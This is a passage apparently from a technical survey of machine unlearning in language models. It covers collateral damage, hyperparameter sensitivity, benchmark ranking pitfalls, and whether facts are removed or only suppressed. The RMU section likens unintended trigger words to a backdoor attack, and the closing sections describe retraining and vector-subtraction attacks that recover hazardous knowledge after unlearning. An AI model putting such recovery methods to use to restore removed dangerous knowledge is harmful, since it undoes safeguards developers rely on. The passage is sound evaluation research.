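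This conclusion seems right for a privacy request, because the model could keep the date only by keeping something it learned from the erased text. It fits less well when a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge but doesn't object to the harmless facts in the same documents. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary by topic instead. They want the model to keep every fact outside the forget topic, wherever it learned that fact, so by their rule losing the bridge's date would be damage.

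Researchers working on released language models have no retrained version to compare with, so they usually compare with the original model. The damage they measure then includes both kinds of loss. The error is probably small when the forget set is a few passages whose facts also appear in many other places.

### Why the damage falls close to the forget set

Dolgova and Stich worked out the damage for linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of an example's features. The developer wants to delete one example, with features $x_f$, and takes $T$ steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. For a retained example with features $x_q$, the expected squared error then exceeds the retrained model's by about

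$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2 \times \frac{(G - 1)^2}{|x_f|^4} \times \sigma^2,$$

where $G$ is the error on the deleted example after the run, divided by the error before it.

The first factor is the squared overlap between the two examples. Every ascent step adds a multiple of $x_f$ to the weights, so it can change the prediction for $x_q$ only through this overlap. (In a linear model, the dot product of gradients that governs a GradDiff step is proportional to the same overlap.)

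The second factor measures how far ascent has gone. Each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1 + 2\eta|x_f|^2$, so $G$ is that number to the power $T$, and the damage grows exponentially with the number of steps. The last factor, $\sigma^2$, is the variance of the label noise, which sets the size of the error before ascent. The formula omits a remainder that shrinks as the training set grows. Deleting one example from a large training set would barely change the model, so almost all of the change ascent causes is collateral damage.

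The table shows the formula's values, in multiples of $\sigma^2$, for examples of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Overlap with the deleted example | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 21.8 | 1,129 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.7 | 349 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.27 | 13.9 |

The nearest example always suffers 81 times as much as the farthest, but a long enough run badly harms the farthest one too.

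Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They deleted half of the couch images and compared the unlearned models with retrained ones. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
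| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent made the model stop recognising a third of the retained couches, but couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained images, so the loss barely affects overall average accuracy. The model was about equally accurate on deleted and retained couches, which suggests that ascent made it worse at couches in general. It also still recognised far more of the deleted couches than the retrained model did, so it had not forgotten enough.

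Training on the retain set may hide this problem without solving it. Dolgova and Stich proved this for random labelling, which gives each forgotten example a new random label at every step and so pushes the model towards a 50% prediction. One example is a classifier with two weights that turns a score into a probability. Its one retained example, $(1, 0)$, should have a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and the forgotten example is $(1, 1)$. Random labels push the forgotten example's score to 0, while training on the retained example holds its score at 2. Together they give weights of $(2, -2)$, whereas the retrained weights are $(2, 0)$.

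The retained example shows no damage, but a new example at $(0.5, 1)$ gets a score of −1 instead of 1, so its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If both original examples belonged to the same class, GradDiff would do worse, because it would keep pushing the forgotten example's score below 0.

The cause here is the wrong target for the forgotten example, which the retrained model would have given a score of 2. The local teacher in the table is Dolgova and Stich's attempt at a better target. They train a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then train the unlearned model to copy its predictions on the deleted images. This brought the model much closer to the retrained one. When they chose the 1,000 images at random, the teacher almost never recognised a deleted couch, and the unlearned model forgot far too much. They have tested the method only on image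 classifiers, deleting part of a single class.

### Damage from one topic to another

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far damage spreads in language models. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, divided evenly among ten topics. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own predictions with the true token's logit lowered.

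Their measure is the unlearned model's perplexity on a set of passages divided by the original model's perplexity on the same passages, so 1 means no change. With gradient ascent on Llama, the ratio averaged 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 on passages about other topics. These ratios correspond to loss increases of about 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88, so the loss on unrelated topics rose more than half as much as the loss on the text that ascent was meant to remove.

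On the forget set, where a higher ratio reflects intended forgetting, gradient ascent brought the ratio to 12.85 on Qwen, while NPO and UNDIAL stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 on both models. For every model and method, the average ratio was lower for the same topic and lowest for other topics, so NPO and UNDIAL also did much less collateral damage than gradient ascent. But they had forgotten much less, and Su and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal levels of forgetting.

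Perplexity can rise without the model losing facts, so Su and colleagues gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on passages about the same topic and 2.9 on passages about other topics. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the collateral damage was much smaller than the perplexities suggest and barely depended on the topic.

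Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, using features of the texts. The most useful feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test passages, and greater distances went with less damage. The accuracy of the predictions is hard to judge because the paper reports different results for what appears to be the same test. For UNDIAL, it gives rank correlations with the measured damage of 0.86 to 0.90 on both models in one place, but 0.59 on Llama in another.

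### Forget sets that do not match the model's knowledge

A person who asks for erasure cannot see what the model has memorised, so the request may cover too little or too much. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of such requests on Llama-2-7B-chat, trained on TOFU with only ten facts about each of 20 target authors. One request listed five of those ten facts, and a second listed the same five plus five the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability of the right answer before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

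| Facts tested | Before | After the first request | After the second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the first request, the model's recall of the omitted facts about the target authors declined only slightly more than its recall of facts about other authors. Forgetting did not spread to the rest of what the model knew about a person, so an incomplete request leaves the omitted facts exposed. The second request removed the listed facts about as well as the first but did much more damage to the model's other knowledge.

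Part of the reason is that ascent pushes hardest on tokens to which the model already assigns a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.995 gets an initial push of 0.005. A token from a fact the model never learned may start at a probability of 0.05 and get an initial push of 0.95, even though there is nothing to forget.

The direction of the unlearning update also affects how much it damages retained knowledge. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of building a forget set without access to the original data. In the worst, 91% of the requested facts were outside the true forget set. The gradient for those facts had a cosine of 0.84 with the retain gradient, and unlearning raised the retain loss from 0.45 to 3.98. In the best, 54% were outside the true forget set, the cosine was 0.28, and the retain loss rose only to 0.56.

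NPO offers no protection on its first step, which is plain gradient ascent even for a fact the model never learned. The inverted hinge loss should do better, since its gradient is small for such facts, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

The best forget set tested came from prompting the model for everything it knows about a person, breaking the answers into single facts, asking follow-up questions, and keeping only the answers the model repeated consistently. After gradient ascent with this set on TOFU, the model gave the forgotten answers a probability of 0.37 and the retained ones 0.62. With a forget set in the style of RWKU, an earlier benchmark that also prompts the model for text about a person, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.37. Even so, more than half of the facts collected for the best set were outside the true forget set.

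The omitted facts in this experiment seem to contradict the idea that damage falls on nearby facts, since facts about the same author should be closer to the forget set than facts about other authors. A likely explanation is that distance depends on the model's internal vectors, not on what a person would consider related. TOFU's questions all have a similar form and concern invented authors, so their vectors may be almost equally close to those of the forget set.

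### How narrowly to forget and how broadly to retain

Peleg and colleagues argue that forgetting and retaining require opposite kinds of generalisation. A forget set holds a few facts, which the model must fail to give however the question is phrased. The model must retain everything else it knows, and training can cover only a tiny sample of that.

The SUITE test data covers four topics, with 25 facts for each. For the Challenger disaster, a direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart that many seconds after liftoff, and an indirect question identifies the disaster only by its date. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

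The retain questions span 16 levels of distance from the forget set, starting with other facts about the same shuttle. Some have the same form as a forget question but a different subject, such as how long after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others share a word with the forget set, such as one about the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

Peleg and colleagues trained models with several unlearning methods on SUITE's training questions and on a narrower set of only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on the Challenger topic. Each pair gives the percentage of forget facts the model revealed in answer to at least one question, then the percentage of retain questions it answered correctly. Before unlearning, the model scored 100 and 51.1.

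| Method | Narrow training data | SUITE training data |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16.0 / 23.8 | 4.0 / 45.2 |
| NPO | 96.0 / 40.8 | 12.0 / 39.8 |
| RMU | 100.0 / 46.9 | 100.0 / 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4.0 / 47.1 | 0.0 / 50.5 |

JensUn++, the paper's own method, trains the model to decline to answer forget questions and to match its original predictions on retain questions. For GradDiff, better data recovered most of the lost performance on retain questions. With the narrow data, the model's accuracy on questions that resembled forget questions only in form had fallen from 36% to 6%, and it got none of the other questions about the shuttle right. The narrow data contained no examples of either kind, so the model wasn't trained to distinguish them from what it should forget.

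Better data did not help every method. With SUITE, NPO forgot far more but retained slightly less of the other knowledge, and RMU still left every fact recoverable through at least one form of question. The comparison covers one topic and one small model, and Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods on that topic. They also ran the methods on all four topics, one after another. Accuracy was still hardest to protect on the questions closest to each topic, where it fell from 44.0% to 17.3% with GradDiff and to 38.7% with JensUn++.

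### RMU's false alarms

A word shared with the forget set can be enough to disrupt a model after RMU. When Peleg and colleagues applied RMU using the narrow data, every capitalised "Challenger" triggered the disruption, while lowercase "challenger" had no effect. The model only repeated the word "Answer" when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger".

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, measured this effect on MMLU. They tested models that had been unlearned on WMDP, replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget text. In most subjects, this option would be easy to rule out. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was 19.0% below the original model's after RMU and 30.2% below after adaptive RMU. After NPO, it was 27.8% or 50.9% below, depending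 on which of two retain terms was used.

Dang and colleagues compare this with a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model on altered examples so that a chosen trigger later causes a chosen behaviour. RMU training has the same structure, although the backdoor is unintended. Its forget loss treats every token in the forget text alike, whether the token belongs to a dangerous instruction or is only the name of a virus. If the retain text seldom contains that name, the model can lower its loss by treating the name as the trigger.

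The backdoor account fits the finding that accuracy on the altered questions fell as the target vector got longer. Its mathematics is less convincing. Dang and colleagues assume that a forget word adds small random noise, centred on zero, to the hidden states of a harmless question, but a trigger that sends hidden states towards one fixed vector should shift them in a consistent direction. The account also doesn't explain why NPO, which has no target vector, did worse than RMU.

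Their repair adds noise to the retain term. At each step, the method draws a random vector $\delta$ with small, independent entries and trains the retain states to match a noisy copy of the original ones:

$$\| h(t) - (h_0(t) + \delta) \|^2.$$

Adding noise is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by a forget word. This recovered 34.2% of the accuracy that RMU had lost on the altered questions and 81.7% of what adaptive RMU had lost. Accuracy on WMDP and ordinary MMLU questions stayed about the same. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

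It isn't clear why the repair works for RMU. The noise adds only a constant to the expected loss, as a forget vector redrawn at every step would, so on average it leaves the gradient unchanged. Any benefit must come from how the noise affects individual steps. Dang and colleagues also write that noise cancels the harm from a forget word with high probability, but their theorem's formula for that probability never exceeds one half.

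### Preventing the damage

A retain term mostly repairs damage after the forget term has caused it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for avoiding the damage instead, because pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values and restoring them takes a lot of compute.

Their main tool is disruption masking. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the loss that unlearning minimises and $g_r$ is the retain gradient, the method changes a weight only where the two have the same sign. With $g_u = (-3, 1, 2)$ and $g_r = (0.2, 0.1, -0.3)$, only the second weight changes. The retain loss then falls by $0.1\eta$, whereas the full update would raise it by $1.1\eta$. To first order, a masked step cannot raise the retain loss, because every weight change it allows lowers that loss. One batch poorly represents everything the model should keep, so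 the method takes the signs from a running average of retain gradients.

Besides masking, MUDMAN computes the forget gradient on a copy of the model that it keeps retraining on the forget set, and scales that gradient to a fixed length. TAR, an earlier method, also trains against a relearning copy. Sondej and colleagues compared methods by how much forgetting survived further training on the forget set, and rejected any run that did more than a small amount of damage. MUDMAN beat TAR by 40%, and masking accounted for most of the gain. However, they had removed TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison, and their largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

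Masking individual weights still causes some damage to retained knowledge. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) show why by comparing the weight update for unlearning that the capital of France is Paris with the update for unlearning that the capital of Spain is Madrid. The cosine between the two was 0.84, so removing the first fact should disrupt the second 84% as strongly. A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting what a capital is, or even that a noun should come next, and either change would also harm the Spanish fact.

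For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation vector $a$ that enters it and the gradient vector $g$ that comes back from its output. The cosine between two such updates is therefore

$$\cos(a_1, a_2) \times \cos(g_1, g_2).$$

If the activations for two facts had a cosine of 0.95 and the gradients had a cosine of 0.88, the updates would have a cosine of 0.84, the product of the two. Removing what the two facts share from either the activations or the gradients would reduce this product to zero.

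Before computing the update, CIR finds the average activation over the forget text and the main directions in which activations vary, and subtracts the parts of each activation that lie along them. It does the same for the gradients. If the activations for Paris and Madrid were $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$, their cosine would be 0.99. Without the common direction $(1, 0, 0)$, they would be $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0. Sondej and Yang remove 24 main directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and report that anything from 12 to 48 works about as well.

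Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with facts behind 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and stopped each run once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, which disrupts hidden states, lowered accuracy by at most one point. They then raised the limit to 3% for those two methods. Even so, after an attack that retrained the models on other WMDP facts, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best baseline's on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. The ratios are this large partly because so little of the baselines' forgetting survived the attack. GradDiff did badly mainly because training on its retain set did not protect Wikipedia text, or often even unseen text from the same source as the retain set.

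CIR assumes that whatever is common in the forget text is harmless. This protects grammar and general biology, but it could also protect a dangerous idea that recurs throughout the forget set. Both papers' limits on damage also leave out the areas where damage is most likely. CIR's limit is an average over general text, which could hide serious losses in a few subjects, as the average did for the couches. MUDMAN's test on WMDP allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one point, but Sondej and colleagues first excluded every question on biology and health.

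## Sensitivity to settings, and what it does to comparisons

A developer has to set two to five numbers before running one of these baselines. The table lists the main settings and what goes wrong at each extreme.

| Method | Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Learning rate | The weights barely move and the model forgets nothing | The model can collapse within a few updates |
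| All | Number of updates | The model still gives the forgotten answers | Damage keeps growing, fastest with gradient ascent |
| GradDiff | Retain weight λ | The run approaches pure gradient ascent | The model keeps the forget set or learns it better |
| NPO | β | The push hardly fades, as in gradient ascent | The push fades before the model has forgotten |
| RMU | Layer ℓ | Forget and retain text may still have similar hidden states | Hidden states may already be longer than the target |
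| RMU | Target length c | Later layers can still use the original content | General knowledge suffers too |
| RMU | Retain weight α | Hidden states of retain text drift | Hidden states of forget text hardly move |

The settings also depend on one another. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates moves the weights about as far, so neither number is very informative without the other. In RMU, c has to be larger for deeper layers. GradDiff may have no good λ when the forget and retain gradients point in nearly the same direction.

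Papers also differ in which loss they weight. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, fix the retain loss's weight at 1 and tune a weight γ on the forget loss. Dividing their loss by γ gives GradDiff's usual form with λ = 1/γ, so a forget weight of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 100. A developer who copied 0.01 as the retain weight would get something close to pure gradient ascent.

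### Settings that do not carry over

Chew and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each of eight methods separately. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, the chosen rates ran from $10^{-6}$ for gradient ascent to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. The second rate is 200 times the first, so no shared rate could have suited both methods.

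The useful range of learning rates can also be narrow. In tests of the "don't know" method for removing types of fruit from Qwen3-VL-8B, three learning rates up to $10^{-4}$ left accuracy essentially unchanged after eight passes. The method worked at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, so a researcher who stopped at $10^{-4}$ would have reported that it fails.

Even researchers who search for settings search different ranges. For NPO, Dorna and colleagues tried values of β between 0.05 and 0.5. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tried values between 0.6 and 1.2 in *Open-MMUnlearning*, a code library and comparison for models that take images and text. The loss behaves very differently in these two ranges. Suppose the probability of a one-token answer has fallen from 0.90 to 0.01. As β rises through the first range, the weight NPO gives the example falls from 89% to 19% of what gradient ascent would give it.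 In the second range, it falls from 13% to 1%.

Both groups also tried RMU at layers 6, 11 and 16. Layer 16 is the last layer in the model Dorna and colleagues used, but the model in *Open-MMUnlearning* has at least 24.

Tang and Khanna give an example from their own method, which adds a term to an existing unlearning loss. The term pushes the hidden states of forget text away from those of retain text, and they fixed its weight at 1. That weight gave a privacy leakage of 6, close to the ideal of zero, with GradDiff on TOFU and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the MUSE news articles, the same weight gave 99.7, a sign of severe over-forgetting. They report that lowering the weight on MUSE brings the leakage down to zero and then below it.

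### One set of models, two winners

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the grids for five of them.

| Method | Learning rates (× 10⁻⁵) | Other settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | λ: 1, 2, 5, 10 | 20 |
| NPO | 1, 2, 5 | λ: 1, 2, 5; β: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 27 |
| RMU | 1, 2, 5 | c: 1, 10, 100; layer: 6, 11, 16 | 27 |
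| SimNPO | 1, 2, 5 | Three settings with two values each | 24 |
| UNDIAL | 1, 10, 30 | λ: 1, 2, 5; cut to the true token's logit: 3, 10, 30 | 27 |

The paper states that each method gets 27 trials, but the grids for GradDiff and SimNPO are smaller. RMU's grid also leaves out α, the weight on the retain term. The loss as written in the paper weights both terms equally, whereas Li and colleagues used an α of 350 or more in the original RMU runs. This difference may explain part of RMU's low utility in the paper's results.

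Each unlearned model received three scores from 0 to 1. The memorisation score combines four measures of how well the model still knows the answers it was meant to forget, inverted so that a higher score means more forgetting. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of the model's answers about the forgotten authors. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles the retrained one under four attacks that try to detect training data.

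The setting kept for each method was the one with the highest harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. Privacy was not part of this choice because measuring it requires a retrained model. The table shows the results for six of the eight methods. AltPO trains the model to prefer invented alternative answers.

| Method | Memorisation | Utility | Privacy | Two-score mean | Three-score mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
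| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 (1st) | 0.009 (8th) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 (2nd) | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 (4th) | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 (5th) | 0.52 (2nd) |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 (6th) | 0.53 (1st) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 (7th) | 0.42 (3rd) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

GradDiff comes first on two scores and last on three, with exactly the same weights. Its memorisation score is three times the retrained model's, so it has become far worse on the forgotten answers than a model that never saw them. The privacy attacks pick up this difference. The two-score ranking cannot penalise it, and it places six of the eight methods above the retrained model. (The paper gives the retrained model 0.58 in both rankings, but its memorisation and utility scores have a harmonic mean of 0.47.)

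The selection rule may also have contributed to GradDiff's last place. If one of its 20 settings had produced a milder model scoring 0.40 for memorisation, 0.98 for utility and 0.60 for privacy, that model's three-score mean would have been 0.58, enough for first place. But its two-score mean would have been 0.57, so the model that scored 0.87 would still have been selected. The published scores don't show whether any of the 20 settings came close to this, but Dorna and colleagues have released the models, so others could check.

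The same rule also favoured as much forgetting as possible for SimNPO. SimNPO ended near the retrained model's level only because none of its 24 settings forgot much more without losing a lot of utility.

The averaging method also affects the ranking. GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 determines its rank under a harmonic mean. If the three scores were combined with an arithmetic mean instead, GradDiff would get 0.59 and rank second, behind SimNPO at 0.65.

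### Tuning on the forget set

Dorna and colleagues defend choosing unlearning settings by their effect on the forget set, because the forget set can be the very data the developer needs to remove. Their condition is that the developer uses only measurements available before release. A developer who must remove 20 authors, for example, has the text about them and can keep adjusting the run until the model no longer reproduces it. This differs from tuning on test data, which is usually a serious mistake because a test set represents future data, and a model chosen for its score on those examples will tend to do worse on new ones.

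This defence doesn't cover the retain set, which is only a sample of what the model should keep. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, found that NPO and UNDIAL could raise model utility on TOFU above that of the original model. This happens because both methods train on retain answers that are also part of the utility test.

The defence is also weaker when the forget set is only a sample of what the model should forget, as in WMDP. Chew and colleagues examined this by training on five images of each person, landmark, car brand or fruit and testing on ten new ones. In a typical run, the model seemed to have forgotten more on the training images than on the new ones. The gap was much smaller when the questions used only text.

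### Opposite verdicts from one configuration

In Chew and colleagues' test of shared settings, RMU beat KL minimisation on LLaVA-1.5-7B at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and lost to it at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They scored each model by its average performance on retained concepts minus its average on forgotten ones, using only new examples. A paper that compared the two methods at only one of these rates could have reported either as the clear winner, depending on the rate.

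After separate tuning, GradDiff's average gap between retained and forgotten concepts was 61 points on LLaVA, compared with 34 for the next best method. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its gap was 54, behind SCRUB's 59. However, like the two-score ranking, this score puts no limit on the credit a method gets for forgetting. GradDiff's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images of retained concepts fell from 72% to 48% on LLaVA.

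They also did not vary GradDiff's retain weight in their search, and they seem to have run NPO without a retain term, which may be why NPO came last on both models. On Qwen, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have improved their results further.

The upper limit on the learning rate probably mattered most for KL minimisation, whose rank seems to depend on which rates the researchers allowed. It came third on LLaVA, where the grid went up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and seventh on Qwen, where the grid stopped at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a rate at which the method removed almost nothing.

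Chen and colleagues again used a model that takes images and text, but they divided the 150 configurations they trained unevenly among ten methods. Gradient ascent got 3, GradDiff got 9, and NPO, RMU and MIP-Editor got 27 each. GradDiff tied for first place with MIP-Editor, a newer method that edits selected paths of neurons. Both had an overall score of 0.647, which is an ordinary average of forgetting, utility and robustness to attacks.

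We can learn little about either method from the tie, because the overall score barely differs between good unlearning and none. The model before unlearning scored 0.622 and the retrained model 0.638. The average also hides severe damage. On one of the retain sets, GradDiff's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images fell from 36.7% to 0.9%.

When scores are this close, trying more settings for one method than for another can change the ranking. Suppose a method's settings made no real difference and its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 3 runs would be about 0.008 above the average, the best of 9 about 0.015 and the best of 27 about 0.020. The difference between 3 and 27 tries, about 0.012, is larger than the 0.007 between first and third place in this comparison. Chen and colleagues also chose the settings on the same data they used to report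 results, and they warn that their scores may be optimistic and that small differences mean little.

Giving every method the same number of trials removes this advantage but creates a smaller one for simple methods such as GradDiff, because 27 trials cover two settings fairly densely but allow only three values each for three settings. An equal budget also doesn't ensure that the trials go to the settings that matter. None of these three comparisons varied RMU's α.

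### Whole curves instead of single points

Shkabrii and colleagues plot the forgetting and utility of every setting rather than choosing one setting per method. They keep the settings that no other setting of the same method beats on both measures, and these points form the method's trade-off curve.

Each curve shows, for every level of forgetting, the highest utility among settings that forget at least that much. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the retrained model or another known target, and utility is a fraction of the original model's. Each curve is summarised by the area under it.

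Suppose method A reaches forgetting and utility of (0.4, 0.95), (0.8, 0.70) and (1.0, 0.30), and method B reaches (0.6, 0.90) and (1.0, 0.50). Their areas are

$$A = 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.72,$$
$$B = 0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.74.$$

B has the larger area and is better for a developer who needs complete forgetting. A is better for a developer who needs 80% forgetting, since it keeps 0.70 of the utility at that level and B keeps 0.50. Picking the highest harmonic mean would select A, whose middle point scores 0.75, over B, whose best is 0.72. Applying Xiao and colleagues' 95% limit on utility would also select A, because only A has a setting that meets it.

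Fixing the selection rule before the runs takes no extra work and prevents researchers from choosing whichever rule favours their method. But the rule still depends on a judgement about how much damage is acceptable, and two reasonable rules can favour different methods. Reporting the full curve lets readers apply their own rule.

Curves take a lot of compute, however. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings for seven methods on eight tests, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors. The grids of Dorna and colleagues contain 199 combinations in total, and they say a run on their 1-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes, so the whole comparison would take about 50 hours.

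The area has weaknesses too. Forgetting more than the target neither raises nor lowers it, so a model that forgets far too much can still get the maximum score. Each setting also ran with a single random seed, and a curve built from the best of many runs will include some that did well by chance.

### How much of the lead survives

The paper that introduced MANU, a method that removes selected neurons, reported better results than GradDiff on the MLLMU-Bench benchmark. The two comparisons that tuned each method separately did not reproduce that lead. Chew and colleagues found a larger gap between retained and forgotten concepts for GradDiff than for MANU, at 61 points against 4 on LLaVA and 54 against 22 on Qwen. They used different data, so tuning may not be the only reason their result differs. Chen and colleagues used MLLMU-Bench and also put GradDiff ahead, by 0.647 to 0.627, though they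 tested only three configurations of MANU.

Tang and Khanna report that their added term improved five existing methods in all 25 combinations of method and test. They tuned each existing method first, then tuned the version with the new term again for its own settings. The largest gain was for GradDiff on the MUSE books, where the overall score rose from 0.41 to 0.74. But their GradDiff baseline had hardly forgotten the books and still predicted 94% of the tokens in the test passages correctly, although GradDiff's usual fault is forgetting too much. They ran every method for ten passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and a learning rate or forget weight that was too low would produce this result.

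They also ran a more informative test on TOFU, with SimNPO and NPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the model for five passes with only the retain loss and the new term, then for ten passes with the unmodified method. They compared this with 15 passes of the unmodified method. SimNPO's score was 0.688 after the usual ten passes, 0.734 after 15, and 0.771 with the new first stage, so more than half of the gain came from training for longer. For NPO, the scores were 0.648, 0.654 and 0.704, so longer training explains only about a tenth of the gain. They did not run this test with GradDiff.

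The curves are better evidence for newer methods. Shkabrii and colleagues propose PINT, which trains a model so that its hidden states on forget text carry no information about the next token. Its average area was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best of six baselines. The lead was largest on a test where the model had been pretrained with random noise added to its inputs, and the task was to remove every detectable trace of that noise. PINT did so while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 63% for the best baseline. The smaller differences on the other tests are less certain, because Shkabrii and colleagues varied GradDiff's retain weight on TOFU and the noise test but not on MUSE or WMDP.

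They also found a weakness in RMU that remained after they tuned its layer and other settings. They taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then made it forget 256 of the occupations. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance. Accuracy on the same people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU but only to 97% with PINT. RMU's single target for all forget text probably makes it hard to separate two facts about the same person.

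Newer methods are also more likely to have a real advantage over GradDiff when the goal is to match a retrained model. Xiao and colleagues searched GradDiff's settings on TOFU and found no model that kept its utility and came close to passing the forget-quality test. But newer methods don't pass reliably either. GradDiff with Tang and Khanna's added term reached a forget quality of 0.52 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, well above the 0.05 needed to pass, but only 10⁻¹⁰ on the 8-billion-parameter model.

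None of these studies searched GradDiff's learning rate, retain weight and stopping point together, repeated the runs with several random seeds, and chose the setting closest to a retrained model. There is also little evidence for large models, since none of the comparisons goes beyond 8 billion parameters. Shkabrii and colleagues applied PINT to Llama-3-70B, where it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and on MMLU by only 0.2 points, but they report no baseline at that size.

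## Removed or only suppressed

All the scores compared so far depend on what a model outputs. If a model no longer names Carmen Montenegro's genre, unlearning may have removed the fact from its weights. Or it may have only suppressed the fact, so that the weights still hold it but a later layer keeps it out of the answer.

A small example shows why outputs alone can't tell us whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Each layer adds to a token's hidden state, so a logit is roughly the sum of the layers' contributions. Suppose there are only two possible genres, and one of them, "romance", has a logit of 1 in every model below.

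| | Original model | Fact removed | Fact suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers add to "fiction" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Last layers add to "fiction" | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Final logit of "fiction" | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "fiction" | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Both unlearned models answer "romance" with the same confidence. But anything that weakens the last layers' influence on the answer would bring "fiction" back in the model that suppresses the fact and have no effect in the model that lacks it.

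### What evidence could tell them apart

The retrained model is again the natural standard. A fact is gone if the unlearned model needs as much training to learn it as a model that never had it. Mandal and Gottwald compared image generators this way and found that one unlearned model relearned forgotten faces more easily than a model that had never trained on them learned them.

Researchers who work on released language models have no such model to compare with, so they look for traces of the knowledge. They can ask for the fact in another way, examine the hidden states, undo part of what unlearning changed, or retrain the model on related material.

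Failing to find knowledge in a model is weak evidence that it was removed. Li and colleagues found almost no hazardous knowledge when they probed the hidden states after RMU, but subtracting the junk vector that RMU adds recovered much of it.

Finding the fact after unlearning is strong evidence that it was only suppressed, provided that the test did not supply it. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests put substantial new information into the model and so may hide how well the unlearning worked. In the extreme case, a model retrained on the test questions would score highly even if it had never had the facts. A model without the knowledge should therefore fail a fair test.

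### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test and applied it to GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. They split the facts that a method was supposed to have removed into two parts, retrained the model on one part, and then asked it about the other. Accuracy on the held-out facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

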